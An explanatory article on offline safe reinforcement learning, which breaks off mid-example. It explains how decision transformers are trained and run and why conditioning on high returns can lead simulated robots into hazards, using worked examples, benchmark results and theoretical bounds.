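# Decision transformers in offline safe reinforcement learning: why return-conditioned sequence models can ignore future risk

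## What is offline safe reinforcement learning?

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recordings, without the trial and error of ordinary reinforcement learning. The program must earn as much reward as it can while keeping a measure of harm under a limit. One of several families of methods for this problem uses decision transformers, which are sequence models that predict the next action from recent history and a requested total reward.

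In one example task, a small robot has to drive across a flat floor to a goal while staying out of several patches called hazards. At every step, the robot's *state* consists of its speed, its heading, and its sensor readings of the goal and the hazards. The robot takes an *action*, here a pair of motor commands. The action leads to the next state, possibly with some randomness, and the robot receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when it makes progress. A *policy* is a rule that maps states to actions or to probabilities of actions. One run from start to finish is an episode, its record is a *trajectory*, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*. In PointGoal1, a widely used simulated version of this task, the state is a list of 60 numbers, the action is a list of 2, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

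### Learning from recordings

A robot that learns by trial and error discovers hazards by running into them, which is tolerable in a simulator. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) gives the example of robots that work around people and should never injure anyone in order to explore. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar argument that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient and would not allow a partly trained one to do so, whereas hospitals already hold patients' treatment histories. The rule that produced such records is called the *behaviour policy*. It may come from a doctor, a human driver, an old controller or a mixture of sources, and the learning algorithm usually has no access to the rule itself.

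Learning from recorded data makes training harmless, but it does not by itself make the finished policy safe to deploy, and nobody has seen the policy run before then.

The central difficulty is *distribution shift*, a mismatch between the situations in the data and those the new policy encounters. To improve on the behaviour policy, the new policy must sometimes act differently, which leads it to different states. Suppose the recordings come from a careful operator who always kept the robot a metre away from any hazard. The learned policy copies this operator almost perfectly, but drifts a few centimetres too far each second until the robot reaches the edge of a hazard. The data contain no examples of how to get out, so the policy has nothing to guide its next action, and a bad action takes the robot even further from the situations in the data.

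Levine and colleagues quantify this using earlier results on imitation learning. Suppose every recorded state comes with the ideal action, and the trained policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in states like the recorded ones. Over an episode of H steps, the best available guarantee is that the expected number of mistakes stays below a constant plus εH². One factor of H arises because the policy can enter unfamiliar states at any step, and the other because it may then keep making mistakes until the episode ends. If the learner can instead collect the states its own policy visits and obtain the ideal actions for them, the bound improves to a constant plus εH. With one error per thousand decisions and 1,000-step episodes, εH is 1, but εH² is 1,000, so the first bound doesn't even rule out a mistake at every step. These are worst cases, and many real systems recover from small mistakes.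 But the dependence on episode length matters here because safety tasks tend to be long.

### The constrained decision problem

The standard formal model is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a *cost* function. At each step, the cost is zero if the robot obeys the safety rule and positive if it breaks it, for example 1 for every step inside a hazard. With a separate limit on cost, rather than a penalty subtracted from the reward, nobody has to decide how many metres of progress a second in a hazard is worth.

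Write R(τ) for the total reward of a trajectory τ, C(τ) for its total cost, and κ for the *cost threshold*. Among all policies whose average cost is at most κ, the problem is then to find the policy π* with the highest average return:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi\,:\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)]\,\le\,\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)] .$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over the episodes that the policy would produce, so the constraint limits the average cost but not the cost of any single episode. With a threshold of 20, a policy complies if nine episodes out of ten have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 200. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) call this a soft constraint and consider it unacceptable for safety-critical industrial uses, where they want a hard constraint that allows no violation at any step. In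 theory, a threshold of zero achieves that, because costs are never negative and so can average zero only if every episode has zero cost. In practice, they point out, a learned estimate of future cost is hardly ever exactly zero, so almost no policies seem to qualify.

A fixed threshold also makes estimation errors more serious for cost than for reward, as Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If the learner overestimates every policy's return by the same amount, the best policy still ranks first. But it must compare each cost estimate with the threshold κ, so a slight underestimate can let an unsafe policy pass, while a slight overestimate can lead to a needlessly cautious one. Offline, the learner cannot check the estimate by running the policy and measuring its cost.

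### Where a policy spends its time

The *occupancy measure* describes how often a policy visits each pair of state and action. In the form that Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, use, with steps counted from zero, it is

$$\rho^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a\mid\pi),$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later visits count for less. Many papers multiply the sum by (1 − γ) so that the values add up to 1. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) has this normalised version, and reads it as the discounted frequency of each pair.

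A three-state example shows how to compute one. The robot begins at Start and can take a shortcut or a detour. The shortcut leads through Hazard to Goal, and the detour leads straight to Goal. Once the robot reaches Goal, it stays there. Each step stands for a whole stage of the journey, and each step in Hazard has a cost of 1. The policy takes the shortcut a quarter of the time, and γ is 0.9.

| State and action | When it occurs | Occupancy | Cost | Occupancy × cost |
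|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, shortcut | step 0, 1 episode in 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Start, detour | step 0, 3 episodes in 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Hazard, drive on | step 1, 1 episode in 4 | 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 | 1 | 0.225 |
| Goal, stay | step 1 in 3 episodes out of 4, then always | 0.675 + 8.1 = 8.775 | 0 | 0 |

The occupancies add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ), as they should. The last column adds up to 0.225, and this is exactly the policy's expected discounted cost. The equality is general:

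$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\sum_{s,a}\rho^{\pi}(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) proves the version for fixed-length episodes in a few lines. The expected cost at one step is the probability of each state-action pair at that step times its cost, summed over all pairs. Adding up the steps and grouping the terms by pair gives the result.

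A limit on expected cost therefore limits how often the robot enters costly states. Without discounting, the occupancy of Hazard is the expected number of visits, 0.25 per episode, and a threshold of 0.2 means that the robot may take the shortcut at most one time in five. Suppose the shortcut earns a return of 10 and the detour earns 6 because it drains the battery. The best policy under that threshold takes the shortcut one time in five, for an average return of 6.8. Efroni and colleagues stress that the optimal policy for a constrained problem may have to be random in this way. This policy is optimal and meets the limit even though the robot drives through the hazard in one of every five episodes on average.

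With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a visit to Hazard at step 50 carries about half a per cent of the weight of a visit at step 0. A correct estimate of discounted occupancy can therefore contain almost no information about late danger unless γ is very close to 1.

Occupancy can also be used to measure *coverage*, which is how often the data contain the pairs that the new policy visits. Han and colleagues use the smallest constant D such that the best policy's occupancy of every pair is at most D times that pair's frequency in the data. If the recorded robot took the detour in 5 per cent of episodes and the best policy takes it in 80 per cent, D is 16. If no recording contains the detour, no finite D exists, and the data alone cannot support any guarantee about it.

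### Safe now, already doomed

Cost marks the steps at which something goes wrong, which may come well after the decision that made it unavoidable. Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second towards a hazard too wide to steer around, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second each second. It needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it can still avoid the hazard from 0.6 metres away but not from 0.3 metres, although the cost is zero in both states.

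Zheng and colleagues call the first kind of state *feasible*, since at least one policy keeps the rule from there on, and the second *infeasible*. To define this exactly they use a function h(s) that is positive when state s breaks the rule and zero or negative otherwise, and then

$$V_h^{*}(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_{t}\,h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

The inner maximum is the value of h at the worst moment ahead, and the outer minimum is the lowest such value that any policy can achieve. A state is feasible when the result is zero or less. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets h to −1 where the cost is zero and to 25 where it is not. With those values, the result is −1 when the robot is at 0.6 metres and 25 when it is at 0.3 metres, although h is −1 at both. At 0.3 metres the robot can no longer avoid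 the violation, so the sensible aim becomes to brake and make the violation small.

This test is stricter than the average limit. Under a threshold of 20, the robot can take a few steps in a hazard without exceeding the limit, so it may be well within the limit even when it can no longer avoid entering a hazard.

An offline dataset can include states where a violation has become unavoidable but no cost is ever recorded. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan et al., 2026) describes data collection in which an outside intervention stops a robot whenever it is about to hit an obstacle. The final state of such a trajectory has cost zero, even though momentum would have carried the robot into the obstacle a moment later. Learning methods usually infer that a state is dangerous from the costs recorded after it. Because the record ends at this state,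 a learner that relies on recorded costs will treat the most dangerous states in the data as safe.

### The DSRL benchmark

Most experiments in this field use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). It has 38 tasks and more than 75,000 trajectories, all from simulators. The team trained a range of online safe-learning algorithms under many different cost thresholds, pooled the trajectories collected during training, and thinned out near-duplicates. The behaviour policy is therefore a deliberate mixture of cautious and reckless policies.

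| Simulator and tasks | Number of tasks | Steps per episode | Trajectories | Cost thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium: Goal, Button, Push, Circle | 16 | 1,000 (Circle: 500) | 40,310 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Safety Gymnasium: Velocity | 5 | 1,000 | 11,399 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Bullet Safety Gym: Run, Circle | 8 | 100 to 500 | 14,498 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive: road driving | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

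The robot among hazards comes from the Goal tasks of Safety Gymnasium (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, *Safety-Gymnasium*, 2023), which builds on the older Safety Gym of Ray, Achiam and Amodei. In Button, the robot has to touch the right button in a series, and in Push it moves a box to a target. Entering a hazard or touching a fragile vase incurs a cost. Circle rewards driving around a ring, but crossing a boundary that cuts off part of the ring incurs a cost. Velocity rewards simulated walkers and swimmers for speed but sets a speed limit. Bullet Safety Gym has its own Circle tasks, and Run tasks that reward fast travel down a lane with boundaries and a speed limit. Its robots are a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant".

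The tasks differ a good deal in difficulty. In Bullet's CarRun, the highest total cost of any recorded trajectory is 40, so every trajectory meets the loosest threshold. In Safety Gymnasium's CarCircle2, the highest is 400. *GAS* (2026) proposes a learning method and tests it on twelve of the tasks. It classes the five with 500-step episodes as complex and the others as simpler.

To compare results across tasks and thresholds, Liu and colleagues report *normalised cost*,

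$$C_{\text{normalised}}=\frac{C_{\pi}+\epsilon}{\kappa+\epsilon},$$

where C_π is the policy's measured total cost and ϵ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A policy that averages a cost of 30 against a threshold of 20 scores 1.5, and anything above 1 counts as unsafe. Each published figure is a mean over three thresholds, three training runs and 20 test episodes, so a score below 1 can coexist with single episodes far over the limit. They rescale reward as well, so that 0 and 1 correspond to the lowest and highest returns on record for the task.

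The benchmark's simplest baseline is plain imitation. A policy that copies all the Safety Gymnasium data has an average normalised cost of 3.03 and a reward of 0.46. Copying only the trajectories within the cost threshold lowers the cost to 0.75, but also lowers the reward to 0.34. That average includes some bad failures. On CarCircle2, the policy trained only on compliant trajectories still had a cost of 3.38, more than three times the permitted level. The benchmark does not isolate the reason, but this is what one would expect if small copying errors carried the car into states that the safe trajectories don't show how to recover from.

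## How is a decision transformer trained and used?

Training a policy by imitation requires choosing which recordings to copy. Copying all of them reproduces the bad driving along with the good, while copying only the best discards most of the data. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed keeping every trajectory and labelling each step with the reward that came after it. The model learns which actions preceded high returns and which preceded low ones, and at deployment the user asks for a high return. This approach is called *return-conditioned supervised learning*, and a decision transformer implements it with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the trajectory to a sentence and the desired return to a prompt.

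### From a recording to training examples

The first job is to compute the *return-to-go*, the reward still to come at each step:

$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'} .$$

For example, a robot's action might be a single steering command between −1 (hard left) and 1 (hard right), and a recorded episode might have four steps.

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Return-to-go | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
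| 1 | s₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | s₂ | 0.8 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | s₃ | 0.9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | s₄ | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Returns-to-go are easiest to calculate backwards. The last one is the last reward, 2. Adding the reward of step 3 gives 5, and adding the rewards of the two earlier steps gives 7 and then 8. Rewards are not discounted, so a reward 900 steps away counts as much as the next one. Chen and colleagues consider this an advantage because discounting can make a policy short-sighted.

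The trajectory then becomes one long sequence. Each step contributes three *tokens*, the items that a transformer processes, in the order return-to-go, state, action:

$$8,\ s_1,\ 0.5,\quad 7,\ s_2,\ 0.8,\quad 5,\ s_3,\ 0.9,\quad 2,\ s_4,\ 0.4 .$$

The cost column has disappeared. The original method has no place for it.

Training uses windows of K consecutive steps, or 3K tokens. Chen and colleagues set K to 20 for simulated walking robots and to 30 or 50 for Atari video games. With K = 2, one window from the example is 7, s₂, 0.8, 5, s₃, 0.9. Each kind of token has its own learned linear layer, which turns the token into a vector of a fixed length. The network adds a learned vector that encodes the step number.

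The transformer combines these vectors through *attention*. From the vector at position i it computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, and then outputs a weighted average of values:

$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp\langle q_i,k_j\rangle}{\sum_{j'\le i}\exp\langle q_i,k_{j'}\rangle}.$$

A position gets a large weight if its key matches the query. The restriction to j ≤ i is the *causal mask*, which hides everything later in the sequence. Without it, the network could copy the action it should predict. In the example window, the prediction for step 3 comes from the output at s₃, which can depend on 7, s₂, 0.8, 5 and s₃ but not on the recorded action 0.9.

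For continuous actions such as steering, the loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions, averaged over the steps in the window. If the network predicts 0.6 and 0.8 and the recorded actions are 0.8 and 0.9, the squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01, so the loss is 0.025. For discrete actions such as button presses, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the recorded action. Training consists of adjusting the network to lower this loss. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns-to-go, but this did not improve performance.

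A decision transformer trained with squared error can steer into an obstacle, because the prediction that minimises this error is the mean of the recorded actions that fit the input. If half of those actions steer left around the obstacle (−0.8) and half steer right (0.8), the mean is 0, which is straight ahead. A model that outputs a probability distribution over actions can avoid this problem.

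The window of past steps matters, at least in Atari. When Chen and colleagues cut K to 1, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. They suggest that the history helps the network identify which of the many policies in the data produced the current episode.

### Running the model

At deployment, future rewards don't exist yet, so the user has to supply the first return-to-go. The model takes this number and the first state and outputs an action. The robot executes the action, which produces a reward and a new state. A program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go, appends the new tokens, drops anything older than K steps and runs the model again.

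Suppose the user asks for a return of 8 over four steps, and the first three rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The return-to-go tokens are then 8, 7, 5 and 5. The last token conditions the model on earning 5 in a single step, although the robots in the training data may never have earned more than 3 in their final step.

This could not happen in training, where the return-to-go was computed in hindsight from recorded rewards, so subtracting the final reward always left exactly zero. At deployment, the same number in the same position is a requested return that may not be achievable, and nothing in the input marks the difference. If a reward is lower than expected, the total requested return stays the same and the robot has to make up the shortfall in fewer steps. A request that was realistic at the start can therefore become unrealistic halfway through.

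Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that most return-to-go tokens in the window are also redundant. The difference between two successive tokens is a reward the robot has already received, so only the latest token contains information about the future. They built a version that uses only that token and tested it on nine datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark without costs. The datasets come from three simulated walking robots, Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, and a score of 100 corresponds to an expert policy. The average score rose from 75.0 to 82.6. In both versions, a single number contains all the information about what should happen in the rest of an episode, which may last 1,000 steps.

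Chen and colleagues found a strong correlation between requested and achieved returns on every task they tested, and an almost perfect match on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. Later results are much less favourable. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) starts from the premise that the original model cannot align achieved returns with requested ones. In *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, Yang and Zhang (2026) requested returns at regular intervals over the benchmark's whole range, ran 30 episodes for each, and computed the root-mean-square gap between requested and achieved scores. The decision transformer's gap averaged 21.4 points over the nine datasets. On HalfCheetah, the achieved return hardly changed with the request, and the gap was 29.2 points with data from a mediocre policy.

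Two rough estimates help to interpret the gap of 29.2, both assuming that requests are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A policy that ignores the requests and always scores 43, about what the decision transformer achieves on this dataset, would have a gap of about 30. A model that matched every request up to 43 and scored 43 on the rest would still have a gap of about 25, because many requests are far above anything in the data. The measure therefore exaggerates the problem, which may partly explain why the two papers disagree about HalfCheetah. Even so, 29.2 is much closer to the estimate for a policy that ignores the requests.

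### What the model learns with unlimited data

With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to fit any pattern, we can derive exactly which policy this training produces. The derivation below follows *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022).

Let β(a | s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, where s includes whatever history the model receives. Let g be the return-to-go. For each combination of s and g, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the actual frequencies of actions in the data, P_β(a | s, g). Bayes' rule then gives

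$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=P_\beta(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)} .$$

The model takes the behaviour policy's probability of the action, multiplies it by the probability of the requested return after that action, and divides by the overall probability of that return. An action becomes more likely if the requested return followed it more often than average.

In the earlier example, suppose that the recorded robot takes the shortcut through the hazard in a quarter of episodes, and that the shortcut always earns 10 and the detour always earns 6. If the user requests 10, the probability of the shortcut is 0.25 × 1 / 0.25 = 1. The robot then drives through the hazard every time, even if the cost threshold allows this in only one episode out of five. If the user requests 6, the robot takes the detour every time, but the user has to know that 6 is the number that produces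 the safe behaviour.

Now suppose that the outcomes overlap: the shortcut gives a return of 10 on 80 per cent of runs and the detour on 20 per cent, and both otherwise give 6. The overall probability of 10 is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. When asked for a return of 10, the model takes the shortcut with probability 0.2 / 0.35, or 57 per cent, and the detour with probability 43 per cent. The shortcut earns 9.2 on average and the detour 6.8, so a method that maximised expected return would take the shortcut every time. The decision transformer imitates the recorded robot's choices, making each more or less likely according to how often it led to the requested return, and does not maximise anything at deployment.

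If the behaviour policy never took an action in some state, β(a | s) is zero and no requested return can make the model choose that action. If the return hardly depends on the present action, the fraction stays close to 1 and the model copies the behaviour policy whatever return the user requests. This may partly explain the weak response on HalfCheetah, where one action out of 1,000 has little influence on the total return.

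Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is optimal under fairly strict conditions. The environment must be deterministic after the starting state, the user must request exactly the best return achievable from that state, and the data must contain that return. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the same formula also gives more weight to actions that happened to be followed by good luck.

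### What the plain model lacks

The most obvious omission from training is a cost signal. Two recorded episodes with a return of 8 have the same return label even if only one of them crosses a hazard, and the model learns to imitate both in proportion to how often they occur. If the robot's sensors detect the hazard, it is part of the state, but training gives no signal that it is bad unless entering it also reduces the reward.

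The model also has no value function, which is an estimate of the total future reward from a state or from an action in a state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training uses no critic, or learned value function. Chen and colleagues left it out deliberately. Conventional offline methods fit a critic and then look for actions with high estimated values, which tends to select actions whose values are overestimated. These methods therefore need some built-in pessimism about unfamiliar actions. A decision transformer avoids this failure because it never optimises against a learned estimate, but it also has no estimate of whether a request is achievable from the current state.

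A decision transformer also does not predict next states, so it cannot represent the consequence of an action it is about to take, such as the robot's position two seconds after it fails to brake. Chen and colleagues contrast their model with the Trajectory Transformer, which appeared at about the same time and predicts states and returns as well as actions. The Trajectory Transformer can generate several possible futures and choose among them, whereas a decision transformer runs its network once per step and outputs an action without searching over alternatives.

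Any foresight a decision transformer has must come from correlations in the recordings. If robots that later earned high returns usually slowed down at a certain distance from a wall, the model can learn to slow down there, but it does not check whether slowing down is enough to avoid a collision this time.

### Requests beyond the data

Users have reason to request a higher return than any in the data, since offline learning aims to do better than the recorded behavior. Chen and colleagues used expert-level returns as targets for most of their walking robots, and in Atari they used either the highest return in the dataset or five times that. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* that users usually set the initial target above the theoretical maximum return, but that a target much too high or too low generally harms performance.

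The reweighting formula is undefined when the requested return never occurs, because P_β(g | s) is then zero and the formula divides by it. Yang and Zhang make the equivalent point that the supervised term of the loss vanishes when the request exceeds every return in the dataset, because no examples match it. Training then does not determine the output, and the robot's behavior depends on how the network extrapolates.

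Requesting a higher return than any in the dataset sometimes produces one, as Chen and colleagues found in the Atari game Seaquest. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) describes a deterministic two-step task in which such a request would fail. The best possible return is 2, but no recorded trajectory earned more than 1. The paper assumes that a model treats an unfamiliar request as a mixture of familiar ones, so the model bases its response to a request for 2 on the examples with a return of 1. Both possible first actions appear equally often in those examples, so the model is as likely to choose the worse action as the better one.

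*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compares the decision transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives only the current state and the average reward requested per remaining step. When the requested return exceeded the best return in a low-quality Walker dataset, RvS's performance dropped sharply. On two HalfCheetah datasets, with expert-level requests, RvS scored 16.2 and −0.4, while the decision transformer scored 42.5 and 34.5.

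Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the transformer was steadier because its attention can give an unusual return token almost no weight and still predict well from the states. To test this, they merged the return and the state into a single token, so that attention could no longer weight them separately. The modified model followed the requested return much more closely, and its performance fell quickly once that return was outside the range of the data.

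This is a mixed result for safety. Whatever keeps the original architecture steady under impossible requests can also make it unresponsive to achievable ones. Steady returns also do not imply steady costs, which these experiments did not measure. A robot given an extreme request might still earn its usual reward but take a different route through the hazards.

Choosing a good target return is also hard. For RvS, the best target was 80 per cent of the highest recorded return on one Walker dataset and 100 per cent on two others. Researchers usually find the best target by running the policy with several, which requires the trials that offline learning is supposed to avoid. Nguyen and colleagues call the unreliability of these methods "a major barrier for high-stakes deployments".

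### Scores in 2021 and since

In 2021 the decision transformer looked competitive with the best conventional methods. On the nine D4RL walking datasets, Chen and colleagues reported an average score of 74.7, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) and 46.4 for plain imitation. CQL trains a critic to give low ratings to unfamiliar actions. In Atari, the decision transformer beat CQL in Breakout and Seaquest, came close in Pong and scored much lower in Qbert.

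Chen and colleagues had taken CQL's walking scores from its original paper. Later evaluations scored CQL much higher, and the decision transformer no longer led. In *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) measured 83.6 for CQL and 77.5 for the decision transformer. But when they withheld all reward until the last step of each episode, CQL fell to 40.8 while the decision transformer still scored 76.6. In *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Caunhye and Jeewa (2025) found a similar pattern with a four-legged robot called Ant. They also included Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which trains its critic only on actions that occur in the data.

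The table gives average scores from these studies and from the two 2026 papers with the widest comparisons. The last two walking and hand-manipulation rows come from *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, and the maze row comes from Yang and Zhang.

| Tasks | Year | Decision transformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots, reward at every step | 2023 | 77.5 | 83.6 | – |
| Walking robots, reward only at the end | 2023 | 76.6 | 40.8 | – |
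| Ant, reward at every step | 2025 | 97.2 | 105.4 | 110.6 |
| Ant, one success-or-failure reward per episode | 2025 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 83.3 |
| Walking robots, reward at every step | 2026 | 76.2 | 80.6 | 77.0 |
| Robot hand, human and cloned demonstrations | 2026 | 32.2 | 15.6 | 19.7 |
| Ant in a maze | 2026 | 30.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

With frequent rewards, the plain decision transformer is usually somewhat behind. It does better when rewards are rare or when the data consist of a few human demonstrations and copies of them. It does worst in the maze, because a good policy there has to combine parts of different recordings. Eight of the nine decision transformer scores in the 2026 walking figures are identical to those from 2021, so they are not a new test.

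Imitating only the trajectories with the highest returns is a much simpler method and may work just as well, even when rewards are rare. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) trained a small ordinary network to imitate the top 10 per cent of trajectories by return. With the reward moved to the end of the episode, this network scored 78.2 on the walking datasets, against 75.4 for the decision transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine. The transformer took about three times as long to train. Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that imitating the best 10 per cent matched their decision transformer on the walking tasks but did far worse in Atari, where they had little data.

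The strongest descendants of the decision transformer in 2026 add a critic, which the original lacked. The three highest-scoring models in Yang and Zhang's comparison all do this, and they average between 89.8 and 95.2 on the walking datasets. In two of them, the critic pushes the policy towards high-value actions whatever score the user requests. This gives the user less control, and the average gap between requested and achieved scores grows from 21.4 to more than 32 points. Yang and Zhang's own model instead uses the critic to penalise cases in which a higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. It has the highest average score of the three and a gap of only 9.0 points.

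## Why can asking for a high return lead to dangerous actions?

The simplest reason is that dangerous actions sometimes produce high returns. In the earlier shortcut example, asking for a return of 10 sends the robot through the hazard every time, and without a cost input the user cannot ask for a return of 10 achieved safely.

How much cost the model incurs when asked for a high return depends on the recordings. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, a model that fits the data perfectly reproduces the recorded episodes that had the requested return, in the proportions in which they occur, so its average cost equals theirs. In some tasks, asking for a high return therefore reduces cost. When a collision ends the episode, for example, high returns come mostly from episodes without collisions. The user can check whether a task is like this without running a robot,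 by sorting the recordings by return and comparing the average cost at each level.

That check can fail badly when outcomes depend on chance.

### Selection by luck

Suppose the robot makes a single decision. A careful action always gives a reward of 8 and a cost of 0. A fast action succeeds with probability 0.7, giving a reward of 10 and a cost of 0. With probability 0.3 the robot crashes, giving a reward of 0 and a cost of 1. The behaviour policy takes each action half the time, so 1,000 recorded episodes contain about 500 careful runs, 350 successful fast runs and 150 crashes.

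| Requested return | Matching recordings | Action the model takes | Crashes in the matching recordings | Crashes at deployment | Average reward at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 350 | fast | 0% | 30% | 7 |
| 8 | 500 | careful | 0% | 0% | 8 |
| 0 | 150 | fast | 100% | 30% | 7 |

Every recorded episode with a return of 10 used the fast action, so when asked for 10, the reweighting formula gives that action a probability of 1. A request for 0 would produce the same behaviour. The robot then earns less on average than the behaviour policy it learned from (7 rather than 7.5) and crashes twice as often (in 30 per cent of episodes rather than 15 per cent).

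An engineer who inspected the 350 matching recordings would find no crashes. Requesting zero cost as well would change nothing, since all 350 have zero cost. A larger dataset would not help either, because a million episodes would contain the same proportions.

Russo (2026) describes the mistake in terms of occupancy measures in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. The successful recordings reflect both good actions and lucky draws from the environment. A policy that imitates the actions "cannot re-create the luck", so its occupancy measure can differ from that of the recordings. The two measures coincide when transitions are deterministic. In this example, the crashed state has an occupancy of 0 in the successful recordings and 0.3 under the imitating policy.

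Luck and the missing cost signal are separate causes. Luck hides the danger only when the harm also lowers the return, because selecting for high returns then excludes the harmful episodes. If a crash instead left the reward at 10, 30 per cent of the fast recordings with a return of 10 would contain a crash, and averaging their costs would reveal the danger.

The problem grows with the number of risky decisions. Suppose the robot faces the same choice three times in a row and the user requests a return of 30. About 4 per cent of recorded episodes have that return, and in all of them the robot chose the fast action three times and happened not to crash. The model therefore keeps choosing the fast action until the robot crashes, so the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent. If the robot crashes at the first decision, the remaining request is still 30 although at most 20 is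 available, and training does not determine what the robot does next.

### What the theory guarantees

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far the achieved return can fall short of the requested one. Their Theorem 1 applies to episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. It needs three further assumptions:

- *Return coverage.* From every starting state s₁, at least a fraction α of the recorded episodes have exactly the requested return f(s₁).
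- *Near-determinism.* Each action in each state has one usual reward and one usual next state, and the probability of anything else is at most ε. The starting state may still vary at random.
- *Consistent targets.* After every step, the request falls by exactly the reward received, as it does in a decision transformer.

With J(π_f) for the average return of the resulting policy, the theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_1}[f(s_1)]-J(\pi_f)\ \le\ \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2 .$$

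Suppose an environment has one surprise in 10,000 steps (ε = 0.0001), 1 per cent of recordings achieve the requested return (α = 0.01) and episodes last 1,000 steps. The bound on the shortfall is then 0.0001 × 102 × 1,000,000 = 10,200. No return can exceed 1,000, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 100, ε would have to be below about one in a million.

When surprises occur once in 10,000 steps, nearly a tenth of all episodes contain at least one. Only one episode in a hundred achieves the requested return, so surprises are common enough to account for every success in the data, and the theorem cannot rule out that all the successes were luck. The theorem is informative only when surprises are much rarer than successes.

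The model may still work when the guarantee is empty. The proof allows every surprise to wipe out the whole return, but most surprises on a real robot are probably harmless, such as a wheel slipping by a millimetre. The theorem also covers only reward, so a policy could achieve exactly the requested return and still drive through a hazard in every episode.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use small examples to show that the bound is tight up to a constant factor. In one, the first action always earns 0.99, while the second earns 1 with a probability of 1 per cent and otherwise nothing. The behaviour policy takes each action half the time. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the second action, so its average return is 0.01. The user can fix this by asking for 0.99 instead.

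In another example, no requested return makes the model reliably choose the better action. Each of two actions either succeeds, with a return of 1, or fails, with a return of 0. The better action succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but the behaviour policy takes it in only 10 per cent of episodes. The worse action succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and the behaviour policy takes it in the other 90 per cent of episodes. Out of 1,000 episodes, the better action accounts for 90 successes and 10 failures, and the worse action for 90 successes and 810 failures.

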